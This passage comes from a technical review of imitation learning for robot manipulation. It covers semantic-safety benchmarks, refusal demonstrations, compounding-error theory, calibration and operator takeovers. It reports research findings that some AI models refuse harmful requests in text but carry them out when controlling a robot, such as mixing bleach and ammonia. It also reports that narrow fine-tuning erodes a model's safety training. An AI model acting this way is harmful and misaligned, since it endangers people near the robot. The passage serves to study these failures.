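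Song and colleagues also retrained π0.5 with all faces blurred, and the success rate changed by at most one trial per task. The policy evidently relies on arms and bodies, so it would presumably behave the same beside someone who looked frightened. The tests do not replace the person with a moving object, so they do not show whether the policy yields to people in particular or to anything that enters its path.

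### HazardArena and the missing refusals

An operator can demonstrate a retreat, but an operator who refuses an instruction usually leaves no recording. Ordinary datasets therefore contain almost no examples of a robot declining a task it could do. This gap matters for semantic safety, which means avoiding actions that are physically feasible but harmful because of the objects, people or instruction involved.

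*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures semantic safety with pairs of tasks that require nearly the same movement. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a cooktop in the unsafe version. If a policy can do the safe task but not the unsafe one, clumsiness is an unlikely explanation. The benchmark has 51 risk scenarios, and the main simulated experiments use ten pairs.

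Each simulated run has three possible milestones. An attempt means the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object. A commit means the gripper or the object reaches a position from which harm is imminent, such as just above the cooktop. Success means the robot completes the task, which in the unsafe version is the harmful outcome. Each milestone counts only after the one before it, so the success rate can't exceed the commit rate.

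Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations, all of them safe. As training went on, the models got better at the safe tasks and also completed more of the unsafe ones. The researchers also tested π0 on a real arm, running 100 trials per instruction with harmless substitutes, such as a soft mannequin in place of a baby and a disconnected power strip. They compared training on safe tasks alone with training that also included refusal demonstrations.

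| Task family | Safe only: safe tasks | Safe only: unsafe tasks | With refusals: safe tasks | With refusals: unsafe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Inserting an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaners | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
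| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

After training on safe tasks only, π0 completed the unsafe tasks 86% as often as the safe ones. It had learned to hand objects over and did so whether or not they were dangerous. This is the expected result of behaviour cloning, since nothing in the demonstrations makes the handover depend on the object being harmless.

Software generates the refusal demonstrations in HazardArena's simulated training set, because recording them by teleoperation would be expensive and possibly dangerous. Given an unsafe instruction, the robot starts the task, approaches the relevant area and returns to its resting position before the commit point. Chen and colleagues mixed these with an equal number of safe demonstrations. In simulation, training π0 on the mixture cut its average commit rate on unsafe tasks from 61% to 6% and left its success rate on safe tasks at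 36%.

### Why a low figure does not prove understanding

A robot may avoid causing harm only because it fails at the task. In the simulated tests, OpenVLA-OFT completed about 6% of the unsafe tasks on average, the lowest figure of the four models, but it completed only 7% of the safe ones. π0 completed the unsafe outlet task in 44% of runs but reached the commit point in 80%, about the same as the 78% that reached it in the safe version. In many of the incomplete unsafe runs, it fumbled at the last moment. The real-robot table counts only completed hazards, so it doesn't show how often the arm, after refusal training, began a dangerous movement and failed to finish it.

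Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *ManiGuard* with rules against spills, collisions and out-of-order steps. Before fine-tuning, policies seemed to follow the rules in 78–83% of runs, mostly because they often touched nothing. The researchers then fine-tuned them on demonstrations from which software had removed every violation. π0.5 went from engaging with the task in 41% of runs to 84%, and the share of engaged runs in which it broke a rule fell from 54% to 21%. Multiplying these figures gives a violation in about 22% of all runs before fine-tuning and 18% after, a small drop because the robot engaged twice as often. After fine-tuning, the models tested still broke a rule in 21–42% of engaged runs, and more of the same demonstrations did not eliminate the violations.

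In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the failures that remained after refusal training were concentrated in look-alike tasks, such as handing an object to a baby, where the safe and unsafe versions share nearly the same scene, wording and movement. Refusals were much more reliable for the outlet, the stove and flammable liquids, where the words or the scene make the hazard clear. This suggests that the models had partly learned to associate certain surface features with returning to rest, which would be the same causal confusion as in the yellow jacket example, with a word such as "outlet" as the cue.

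On the real robot, though, the handover to a baby fell from 82% to zero, so refusal does not always fail on look-alikes. It may depend on how the objects look and how the instructions are worded. The refusal demonstrations also came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so the results don't show how the robot would treat a new kind of hazard. Learned avoidance can also depend on when the policy takes control. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) reports that several policies that avoided a prohibited task from the start still completed it when they took over midway.

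### Whether the language model's safety training survives

Many language models learn to decline harmful requests before anyone connects them to a robot. There are several reasons to doubt that a vision-language-action (VLA) model built on such a model will keep these refusals, though most of the evidence comes from systems other than robots trained on teleoperation.

A model that refuses unsafe requests in text may carry them out when it controls a robot, even without any robot training. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests when asked for instructions in text, but only 18–25% when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot. The rate was similar in most of the real-robot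 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none in the real-robot trials.

Missing information does not explain the drop in refusals. Given the same list of objects, the models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 cases when asked to plan it in text, but never when they controlled the gripper. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and the ammonia in 21 of 22 real trials in which it controlled the gripper, and still tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21. Each task had only one wording, so the exact percentages may not generalise, but every model refused less when it controlled the robot.

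*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence, also without robots. On one test, a vision-language model refused 78.0% of harmful requests when it had to answer a question about an image, but only 9.7% when it had to locate an object in one. Safety training that included locating objects raised the refusal rate on the locating task to 96.5%. A model seems to need refusal training in the form of output it will produce, which for a VLA means movements. The success of refusal demonstrations in HazardArena is consistent with this.

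Karne and Balaji (2026) provide the most direct evidence on VLAs in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*. They added reasons to simple kitchen tasks, for example that the cream cheese should go into the bowl to make a dog sick. π0.5 completed 97.1% of runs with a harmless reason and 95.4% with a bluntly harmful one. OpenVLA-OFT could not handle the longer instructions. It failed every run with a harmful reason, but also every run with a harmless one, 560 runs in all, so these failures do not show that it is safer.

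Karne and Balaji also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones. They scored it by how often it ranked a harmful instruction above a harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The probe was almost perfect on the vision-language model behind π0.5. On π0.5 itself, its score was 0.03 lower when the instruction stated the harm bluntly and 0.20 lower when the instruction only implied it.

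Robot training thus appears to make harmful intent harder to detect in the model, but the evidence is weaker than it may seem. A classifier that only counted words also scored between 0.97 and 1.00, so the probe on the original model may have relied on vocabulary. π0.5 may also still encode the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. More importantly, a model can recognise harm without refusing to cause it. π0.5's original vision-language model is a base for further training, not a chat assistant, so it may rarely have refused harmful requests even before robot training.

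Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Actions as Language* that fine-tuning a vision-language model on teleoperation data often weakens its reasoning and its understanding of images and text. They reduce the damage by writing the robot's actions as ordinary language and changing only a small part of the network. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) tries to restore the lost abilities afterwards by merging the fine-tuned model's parameters with those of the original. Both papers concern general abilities, and a model could keep its understanding of images but stop refusing harmful requests, or the reverse.

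An experiment with deliberately harmful data gives evidence that fine-tuning can damage safety training itself. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained a small vision-language model, Gemma3-4B, on racist answers to questions about faces. Its misalignment score on unrelated questions about images rose from about 1 to 71 out of 100, taking the worst of three answers each time. Further training on harmless data reduced the score but did not remove the problem. The model did not control a robot, and its training data were very different from a demonstration of someone folding towels, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary teleoperation data.

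No published experiment appears to have trained a vision-language model whose refusals were already well measured on ordinary demonstrations alone, then measured its refusals in both words and movements. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park et al., 2026), a survey of work up to April 2026, also found limited evidence for safety measures that shape a robot policy's actions as it generates them. For now, developers have good reason to test refusals in movement separately, even if the original model refuses well in text.

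### Whose norms the collection protocol encodes

If the policy learns to retreat because operators were told to, whoever wrote the instructions has decided how the robot treats everyone it works beside. Song and colleagues made human safety the overriding rule, which is a sensible default but still settles questions on which people may disagree. A robot that always gives way may never finish its work in a crowded canteen, and a sudden retreat with a full cup of tea could be worse than standing still. Someone who relies on a robot to hold a glass while drinking may not want it to pull back whenever a hand comes near.

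The people in the recordings were also about ten employees of the researchers' institution, all in one workspace. They had been briefed on safety, had an emergency stop within reach, and knew the order of the steps. A child or a visitor who has never seen the robot may move less predictably and want more distance, but the policy's training data includes no such people.

Refusal data encode norms too. HazardArena takes its risk categories from a safety standard for personal care robots and a Google DeepMind report. Fire and electric shock are fairly uncontroversial risks, but throwing away valuables is unsafe only if the owner wants to keep them, and cameras don't show ownership. The researchers' judgements can also be debatable. One of Sun and colleagues' five harmful tasks is to stab a doll, which they acknowledge is not violent in itself. Of the 69 refusals that came before the robot moved,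 35 were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant and another 22 on what the doll represents.

Operators usually have little say in which values their demonstrations carry. The worker in Shanxi said reviewers rejected clips for improper movements, so at his company the reviewers' idea of a proper movement determined what entered the dataset. Developers who buy data or fine-tune a released model inherit such decisions, often without seeing the instructions behind them. Song and colleagues describe the rules their operators followed, so a later developer can decide whether retreating suits a hospital ward and record new demonstrations if it does not.

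## Why errors grow once the operator is gone

A policy learned from demonstrations is most reliable in situations like those the operators recorded. When it runs alone, its errors can lead it into unfamiliar situations, because each error changes what its cameras show next.

Suppose the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left of the cup's handle. An operator notices and steers back, so the recordings mostly show the gripper in the right place. A policy that drifts the same centimetre receives an image slightly unlike any in its training data. Its next command is likely to be a little worse, which moves the gripper further from anything the operator recorded. Researchers call this compounding error. It is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters in use.

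### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the extra cost of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the task's length. Let a task last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 (best) and 1 (worst), and let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy $\pi$ chooses a different action from the operator $\pi^*$ at step $t$, in situations taken from the operator's own runs, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over all steps.

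Until its first mistake, the policy does exactly what the operator would have done, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. In the worst case, that step and all later ones cost 1 each, which adds at most $T-t+1$. Therefore

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; \epsilon T^2 .$$

Ten seconds of movement at 50 steps a second gives $T = 500$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, and if mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step, the policy completes the task without a mistake in $0.999^{500} \approx 61\%$ of runs. The bound on the extra cost is $0.001 \times 500^2 = 250$ step-costs, half the maximum possible.

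A policy reaches an expected loss of 250 only if its mistakes come at the start. One that errs only on the first step, in half of all runs, still has an average error rate of 0.001, but if it never recovers, it loses all 500 steps of those runs. If mistakes are spread evenly and the policy still never recovers, the expected loss is about 107. If it recovers at once from every mistake, the expected loss is at most 0.5. The error rate on held-out demonstrations is the same in all three cases, so it is a poor predictor of how the robot will perform.

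The derivation assumes that the error rate is the true rate in new situations from the operator's runs, not the rate on the training data. It also assumes that the policy's observations contain whatever the operator acted on, which was not so with the block outside the camera's view. Because the cost of each step is capped at 1, it does not measure how serious a harm is, and a spilled drink and a burned hand can both count as 1.

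Errors add less to the total cost when the operator could recover from them quickly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove a bound of $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the operator takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 5$, the bound in the example is 2.5 step-costs instead of 250. For this bound, $\epsilon$ must be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, so their method, DAgger, trains on those situations.

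Plain cloning can also avoid quadratic growth. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied training that maximises the log-probability of the recorded actions, the objective that most current policies approximate. The log-probabilities of the actions in a recording add up to the log-probability of the whole recording, so training limits the chance of departing from it at any step. For an operator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to the task's length. The proof assumes that a single network is used for all time steps and can represent the operator's behaviour. Quadratic growth can return if the operator acts differently in the same situation.

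### Why continuous control can be worse

Both analyses count a step as right or wrong, or compare the probabilities of exact actions. This suits a game with a few buttons, but a gripper command is a continuous number, so a policy that outputs 10.001 centimetres where the operator commanded 10 counts as wrong. By that standard $\epsilon$ is close to 1 at every step and the bound is useless. The size of the errors and how the robot responds to them matter instead.

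A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let $e_t$ be the gripper's distance from where it should be, let $\delta$ be the new error at each step, and let $a$ be the factor by which the robot and policy together multiply an existing error:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + \delta .$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ millimetres, the error after 500 steps is under 1 centimetre if $a = 0.99$, 5 centimetres if $a = 1$, and 1.4 metres if $a = 1.01$. Many arms can't reach 1.4 metres, so in the last case the task would have failed long before. The operator's recordings could be identical in all three cases, because she keeps the error small in each.

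*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives two results on how fast errors can grow. If the robot's physics may be unstable, so that small disturbances grow unless something counteracts them, then for some tasks the error grows exponentially with the task's length for any method that learns only from expert recordings. This includes offline reinforcement learning and methods that infer a reward. If the physics is stable, exponential growth is still unavoidable for simple policies, meaning those that respond smoothly to the current state and add at most a fixed amount of noise.

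The proof for stable physics uses two robots that behave differently, each with an expert whose corrections suit that robot and would destabilise the other. The recordings do not contain enough information to identify the robot the policy will control. A policy that did nothing would be safe on both robots, but it would not imitate either expert. A policy that imitates one expert makes small errors larger on the other expert's robot. In a simulation of such a system, ordinary cloning eventually did worse than sending random commands.

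Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids the problem if the expert's runs are spread widely enough around the usual path, because the recordings then show what to do slightly off course. Operators provide this kind of spread when they deliberately approach a pen cap off-centre.

### Action chunks and injected noise

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) report in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices avoid these worst cases under different conditions. Action chunks help when the physics is stable without feedback. An error then fades by itself while the robot carries out the chunk, and the policy cannot react badly to it in the meantime.

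In simplified form, suppose an error shrinks by a factor $\rho$ per step when left alone, but the policy's reaction to a disturbed image multiplies it by $K$. If the policy looks only once every $\ell$ steps, each round multiplies the error by $K\rho^{\ell}$, which is below 1 when

$$\ell > \frac{\ln K}{\ln(1/\rho)} .$$

For $K = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$, a chunk of 22 steps is long enough. The full theorem has a similar condition, and when the chunk is long enough to meet it, the bound on total error no longer grows exponentially with the task's length. The robot has to execute the chunk, not just predict it. If the physics is unstable, chunks make the errors worse, as they did for a simulated running cheetah, because errors grow while the policy acts without new observations.

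In that case the recordings have to change. Software adds small random disturbances to the expert's commands while the robot carries them out, but stores the commands as the expert gave them. The robot strays slightly, and the recording shows how the expert brings it back. Zhang and colleagues prove that when a policy is trained on a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed runs, its error grows at most in proportion to the task's length, provided the physics is smooth and the expert can stabilise the robot. Random noise is enough because it pushes the robot furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, producing the most examples there. In their simulations, this worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert, but performed very badly when the disturbed commands were stored instead of the intended ones.

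The experts in these noise experiments were trained networks, which don't tire or wait for delayed video. Noise might be harder for a person to handle, and the paper acknowledges that it may not suit very dexterous tasks. An operator would also sensibly switch the noise off while the robot carried hot tea past a bystander, so the recordings with people in them would contain the fewest recoveries from errors.

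### Why many real arms succeed anyway

These theorems concern the worst case, so they rule out a general guarantee but don't show that a typical arm will fail. Most arms are an easier case because the policy usually commands a position or a small movement, and a fast low-level controller drives the motors until the arm gets there. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, note that if the arm simply goes to each commanded position, the worst-case error growth is quadratic again, and chunks of $k$ steps divide it by $k$.

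Real systems can still deviate from this ideal. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added one small error to a movement at many points in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and tracked it for 24 steps. In the demonstrations of a simple lifting task, 21% of the errors at least doubled and none shrank by half or more. In those of hanging a tool, which requires a precise insertion, 31% at least doubled and 1.4% shrank by half or more. Most errors in both tasks did neither. The growth came mainly in the first few steps and then levelled off.

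Letting the policy take a new observation after every step often removed the clear growth but rarely made the error shrink. Over this short span, the typical error stayed about the same size, like the error at $a = 1$ in the simple model, whereas the theory of chunks requires it to fade. One possible reason is that a command such as "two centimetres forward" preserves any offset the gripper already has. Goyal injected only one error at a time, so the measurements don't show how errors from successive chunks add up.

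Chunks still clearly improve results, and Lazzati and colleagues tested why. Their most informative comparison was with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an image from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many separate predictions as an ordinary one, so if chunks helped only by reducing that number, delay should not help.

| Simulated tasks | Single actions, current image | Action chunks | Single actions, fixed delay | Single actions, random delays |
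|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 90 tasks | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| LIBERO, 10 tasks | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic, square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic, hanging a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On LIBERO, the delay alone gave most or all of the benefit. An older image shows the scene before the latest errors built up, so it is more like the operator's recordings. Delay also helps with pauses, such as the brief stop operators made at the handle when opening a drawer, because the current image alone doesn't show how long the policy has already waited. On the harder Robomimic tasks, a fixed delay was not enough, but random delays did almost as well as chunks. The researchers attribute this to an effect like averaging over several different predictors. Reducing the number of decisions, the usual explanation for why chunks work, therefore seems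 to account for at most a small part of their benefit.

How much compounding error matters also depends on the setting. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), plain cloning of single actions succeeded in 0.5% of runs, averaged over 51 manipulation tasks. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding error had a fairly modest influence once the demonstrations covered a moderate range of situations. Going from 200 to 1,000 demonstrations only slightly changed how many actions the robot should carry out before observing its surroundings again.

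A robot that usually finishes the task may still drift by a few centimetres on the way, which is harmless over an empty counter but may matter a great deal beside someone's face. When the robot reaches an unfamiliar position, the demonstrations are no better a guide to the operator's habit of keeping her distance than to her way of grasping the cup.

### A changed body in an unchanged room

The policy can also receive unfamiliar inputs from the first step, even in the room where the operators recorded their demonstrations. A robot knows the position of its arm from sensors in the joints, and each sensor needs a correct zero point. If the zero is off by 4 degrees, the sensor reads 34 degrees when the joint is at 30. When the arm reaches out 60 centimetres, this error at the shoulder misplaces the gripper by about 4 centimetres. An operator hardly notices, because she steers the gripper to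 the cup by eye.

AGIBOT's *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* tested how shifts in recorded joint angles affect a policy trained on them. In the task, the robot's left arm takes a test tube from a rack and hands it to the right arm, which inserts it into another rack. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on four sets of 100 demonstrations, after artificially shifting the recorded angles of all 14 joints in some of them, and ran each resulting policy 30 times on a robot.

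| Training demonstrations | Success in the precise phase |
|---|---|
| All correctly calibrated | 63.3% |
| 25 correct, 75 shifted | 66.7% |
| All shifted, mostly in one direction | 26.7% |
| All shifted, in directions that cancel out on average | 20.0% |

The 25 correct demonstrations account for the difference in success rate between the second and third sets, which is 40 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 59). The two sets share their other 75 demonstrations. Offsets that cancel out on average did not help, presumably because each recording still pairs the images with the wrong joint angles.

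The mixture was tolerable partly because of how the team recorded actions. If the joint sensor adds a constant $b$ to the true angle $q_t$, the recorded change from one step to the next is

$$(q_{t+1} + b) - (q_t + b) = q_{t+1} - q_t ,$$

so the error drops out of the action and remains only in the observation. The AGIBOT team suggests that the policy then learned to trust the images more than the joint readings. Policies trained to output absolute joint angles would probably cope less well.

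When the miscalibration was in the robot that ran the policy, all 30 trials failed. Even allowing for chance, that puts the true success rate below about 10%. The experiment covers one task and one model, and the team says some of its results come from single training runs. Still, someone should move the arm to a known pose and check the readings before a policy runs, since this takes little effort. A developer who ships a policy to customers' robots can't assume that anyone has done this check.

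### Other things the operator supplied

Operators do several jobs that no one lists, including correcting for a crooked sensor and recovering from slips. If a cup slides out of the gripper, the operator opens the gripper and tries again, but data collectors often discard such episodes. A policy trained on the remaining episodes may then continue the task with an empty gripper, as in the Perturbot tests.

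Operators also choose where each demonstration begins. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, trained two kinds of diffusion policy to make a real arm pick up a sweet and drop it into a bin. They then started the arm from positions absent from the demonstrations and disturbed it during the run. Success fell from 68% to 50% for one policy and from 62% to 50% for the other. Because they made both changes together, the figures don't show how much of the drop came from the new starting positions and how much from poor recovery after the disturbances.

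One remedy is to map the region from which the policy can be expected to work. Software varies the arm poses in the demonstrations, generates the image the camera would record from each new pose, and uses the policy's own image-processing network to compare it with the demonstration images. A pose belongs to the region if the target is in view and the image resembles those from the demonstrations. A second controller keeps the arm inside the region while changing the policy's commands as little as possible.

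With this controller, the policies succeeded in 80% and 82% of runs under the same disturbances. Success also rose to about 85% for both policies without any disturbance, so part of the gain comes from correcting their ordinary drift. Ahmed and colleagues' "execution guarantee" means only that a policy performs at its own best rate, and about one undisturbed run in seven still failed. The region is specific to one goal, and the method assumes that nothing new blocks the view of the target. Even when the robot has a familiar view of the cup, moving the cup may still be unsafe.

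Nobody seems to have measured how much policies depend on resets. Between demonstrations, and usually between test runs, a person puts the objects back and returns the robot to its starting pose. A success rate therefore covers only runs that begin from a tidy scene. At the 96 per cent reported for the Mercedes-Benz trial, a robot would complete 24 attempts on average before the first failure, if failures are independent. If a bracket has fallen and nobody picks it up, the next attempt may begin in a scene that no operator would have started from.

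Finally, the dataset omits the operator's decisions not to begin. If a child wanders up to the table, the operator waits, and the dataset has no recording of the wait. The HABIT and HazardArena policies learned to hold back only after researchers added demonstrations of waiting and refusing.

### New places and wrong tasks

All these omissions apply at once when a robot enters a home or factory where nobody recorded demonstrations. Public results show that some robots can work there, but give little information about how often they fail and why. Varied robot data helped π0.5 in unfamiliar homes, but HomeBody's published results cover only two tasks, and the Mercedes-Benz figure comes without a breakdown of the failures.

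Controlled scene changes are easier to interpret. When Ahmed and colleagues put new objects near the sweet, success on the real arm fell from 68% to 48% for one policy and from 62% to 52% for the other. Training on scenes that already contained other sweets reduced the drops to 12 and 2 points. But these figures don't show whether the robot failed by dropping the right sweet or by putting the wrong one in the bin.

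The LIBERO-CF tests with changed instructions separate compounding error from pursuit of the wrong task. Assuming no run was counted as completing both the old and new tasks, π0.5 competently performed the wrong task in about 70% of its failures. Compounding error can't explain these failures, because a robot carrying out a familiar but unwanted task stays close to situations that operators recorded, where its predictions are good. Its movements look as steady as in a successful run.

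How developers should fix a poor result in a new kitchen depends on the kind of failure. If the gripper keeps missing the cup, demonstrating recoveries or checking the joint sensors may help. If the robot smoothly puts away the tea when someone has asked for the sugar, more recovery demonstrations won't change its choice. To tell which problem they have, testers need to record which object the robot reached for, whether it finished a task, and whether that was the task the person wanted.

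## Learning from operators' corrections

A policy that keeps missing the cup with its gripper needs examples of recovery from its own mistakes, which operators can't easily predict. A common next step after behavior cloning is therefore to run the policy, watch where it goes wrong, and record an operator's corrections from there. These corrections also give some information about what the operator will tolerate, though less than one might expect.

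### Labelling the situations the policy reaches

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the method of Ross and colleagues, works in rounds:

1. An expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task. For every situation it reaches, the expert gives the action she would have taken, but the robot carries out the policy's action.
3. The developers add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
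4. They repeat the second and third steps, then keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

In early rounds the expert may control some steps, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

The proof that this helps compares runs in which the expert takes over at different times. Let $J_t$ be the expected total cost when the policy controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest. Then $J_0$ is the expert's cost and $J_T$ the policy's, and

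$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (J_t - J_{t-1}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\,\epsilon_t = uT\epsilon .$$

The runs used to define $J_t$ and $J_{t-1}$ differ only in whether the policy or the expert acts at step $t$. This matters only if the policy chooses a different action from the expert's, which happens with probability $\epsilon_t$. A different action adds at most $u$ to the total cost because the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost over the whole task therefore grows in proportion to the task's length, instead of with its square as in the worst case for cloning.

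This result depends on several conditions. The expert must be able to recover quickly from mistakes. She can easily correct a gripper that is two centimetres off course, but she can't undo a tea spill. If one mistake can spoil the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before. Some policy must also be able to match the expert in all the situations collected, which is impossible if she acts on information that the robot lacks. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, even with unlimited recordings in each round. Taken literally, this could mean thousands of rounds for a ten-second movement, while developers typically run a handful. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters.

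The method can still work well outside these conditions. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, trained a simulated robot to push objects aside until it could grasp a target. Trained on 26,373 labels in each case, the policy succeeded in 87.8% of scenes when the labels included situations from its own runs and 66.7% when they all came from the expert's runs. The expert was another network, which had access to every object's position and could label thousands of situations without tiring.

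### Letting the operator decide when to take over

People are less suited to labelling every step. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that an operator whose commands have no effect gets no feedback on them, so her commands become less reliable. If control keeps switching between her and the policy, the robot seems to respond late, and she may overcorrect.

In their method, the policy runs until the operator judges that it has left the "permitted set" of safe situations. She then takes over, steers back to safety without interruption, and returns control. The computer adds only her part of the run to the training data. In a test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the policy trained this way had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times.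 Kelly and colleagues consider this too little data for a firm conclusion, but their larger simulations also favoured the new method.

However, situations in which the operator doesn't step in get no label, so the proof above no longer applies directly. Kelly and colleagues also warn that the method is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and react to it quickly. A hand that suddenly reaches under the gripper could be such a case. Some newer systems, such as Yu, Lv and colleagues' *ARMADA* (2025), request a takeover automatically instead of relying on the operator to notice trouble.

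### What a takeover reveals about the operator

Each takeover marks a point at which the operator was no longer willing to let the robot continue. Kelly and colleagues used takeovers to estimate a risk threshold for a driving policy made up of several networks. At each takeover, they recorded how much the networks' outputs disagreed, which they call the policy's doubt. They set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the car had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in situations with doubt below the threshold, and 7.5 when it started above it.

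The threshold expresses the operator's tolerance as a level of the network's doubt, since a more tolerant operator would usually wait longer before intervening and let the doubt rise further. But doubt mainly measures how unfamiliar a situation is. If a policy was trained on many recordings of hot tea passing close to people, its doubt could be very low when it repeats the motion.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to step in more fully. Their example is a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter, where a person is more likely to take over if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. The probability of a takeover is

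$$P(\text{takeover}) = \Phi\big(Q_{\text{own}} - Q_{\text{robot}} - c\big),$$

where $Q_{\text{own}}$ is the value of the action the person would take, $Q_{\text{robot}}$ is the value of what she expects the robot to do, $c$ is the effort of stepping in, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the difference in value is 3 for the glass jar and 0.5 for the plastic one, in arbitrary units, and the effort is 1. She then takes over 98% of the time for glass and 31% for plastic. If the controls are harder to reach and the effort rises to 3, she takes over for the glass jar only half the time, although she cares about it just as much.

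In this model, takeovers alone are also not enough to infer her tolerance, because a takeover rate of 84% fits both a difference of 2 with an effort of 1 and a difference of 3 with an effort of 2. The difference could be large because the jar is precious or because she distrusts the robot.

Many takeovers may have little to do with danger. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks. They tended to take over when the robot had made no progress for a while, even though its latest action was about as good, relative to the best available one, as at other times. The study measured progress only towards completing the task, so it could not have identified a takeover made for a bystander's sake. The result is still a concern for robots that work around people, because a robot that waits for someone to pass also makes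 no progress, and this might prompt a takeover.

The timing also depends on experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people the same recorded runs of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. The novices may have tolerated less risk or known less about what the robot could do. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) also found that the timing of corrections depended on several features of the preceding motion, and that a model based only on the quality of the motion predicted the timing less well.

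A lack of takeovers is just as ambiguous. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes Expert Intervention Learning, which counts every stretch without a takeover as good enough. To allow for reaction time, it counts the driving as bad from shortly before a takeover until shortly before the person hands back control. These labels are reasonable if the person is paying attention, but an operator who has looked away, or whose headset doesn't show a bystander flinching, gives the same signal as one who approves.

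Some methods treat the correction itself as a preference. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the policy keeps predicting actions while the operator is in control. Training then uses pairs of action sequences, treating what the robot actually did as preferred and the policy's unused prediction as rejected. Teegavarapu and colleagues' findings suggest caution here too. Their participants' corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations, and the fully trained policy often did something different and better. For example, an operator might grasp an object from the left when the policy has learned to grasp it from the right. Her correction shows one way to continue, but she may not object to the other. Even a reliable estimate of her preferences would describe only how much risk she accepts on behalf of a bystander who cannot intervene.

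### Mulligan and the choice of starting positions

As a policy improves, an operator who supervises it spends more of her time watching it succeed. In *Mulligan* (October 2026), Ankile, Dong and colleagues found that the remaining failures can be highly concentrated in certain starting positions. They ran one policy 50 times from each of 80 starting positions in a simulated task where a robot puts a square nut on a peg. The policy succeeded in 86% of runs, and 95% of its failures came from 25% of the starting positions. These figures imply that it failed about 53% of the time in the hardest quarter and 1% of the time elsewhere. The training data had covered the starting positions evenly, so uneven coverage does not explain the pattern.

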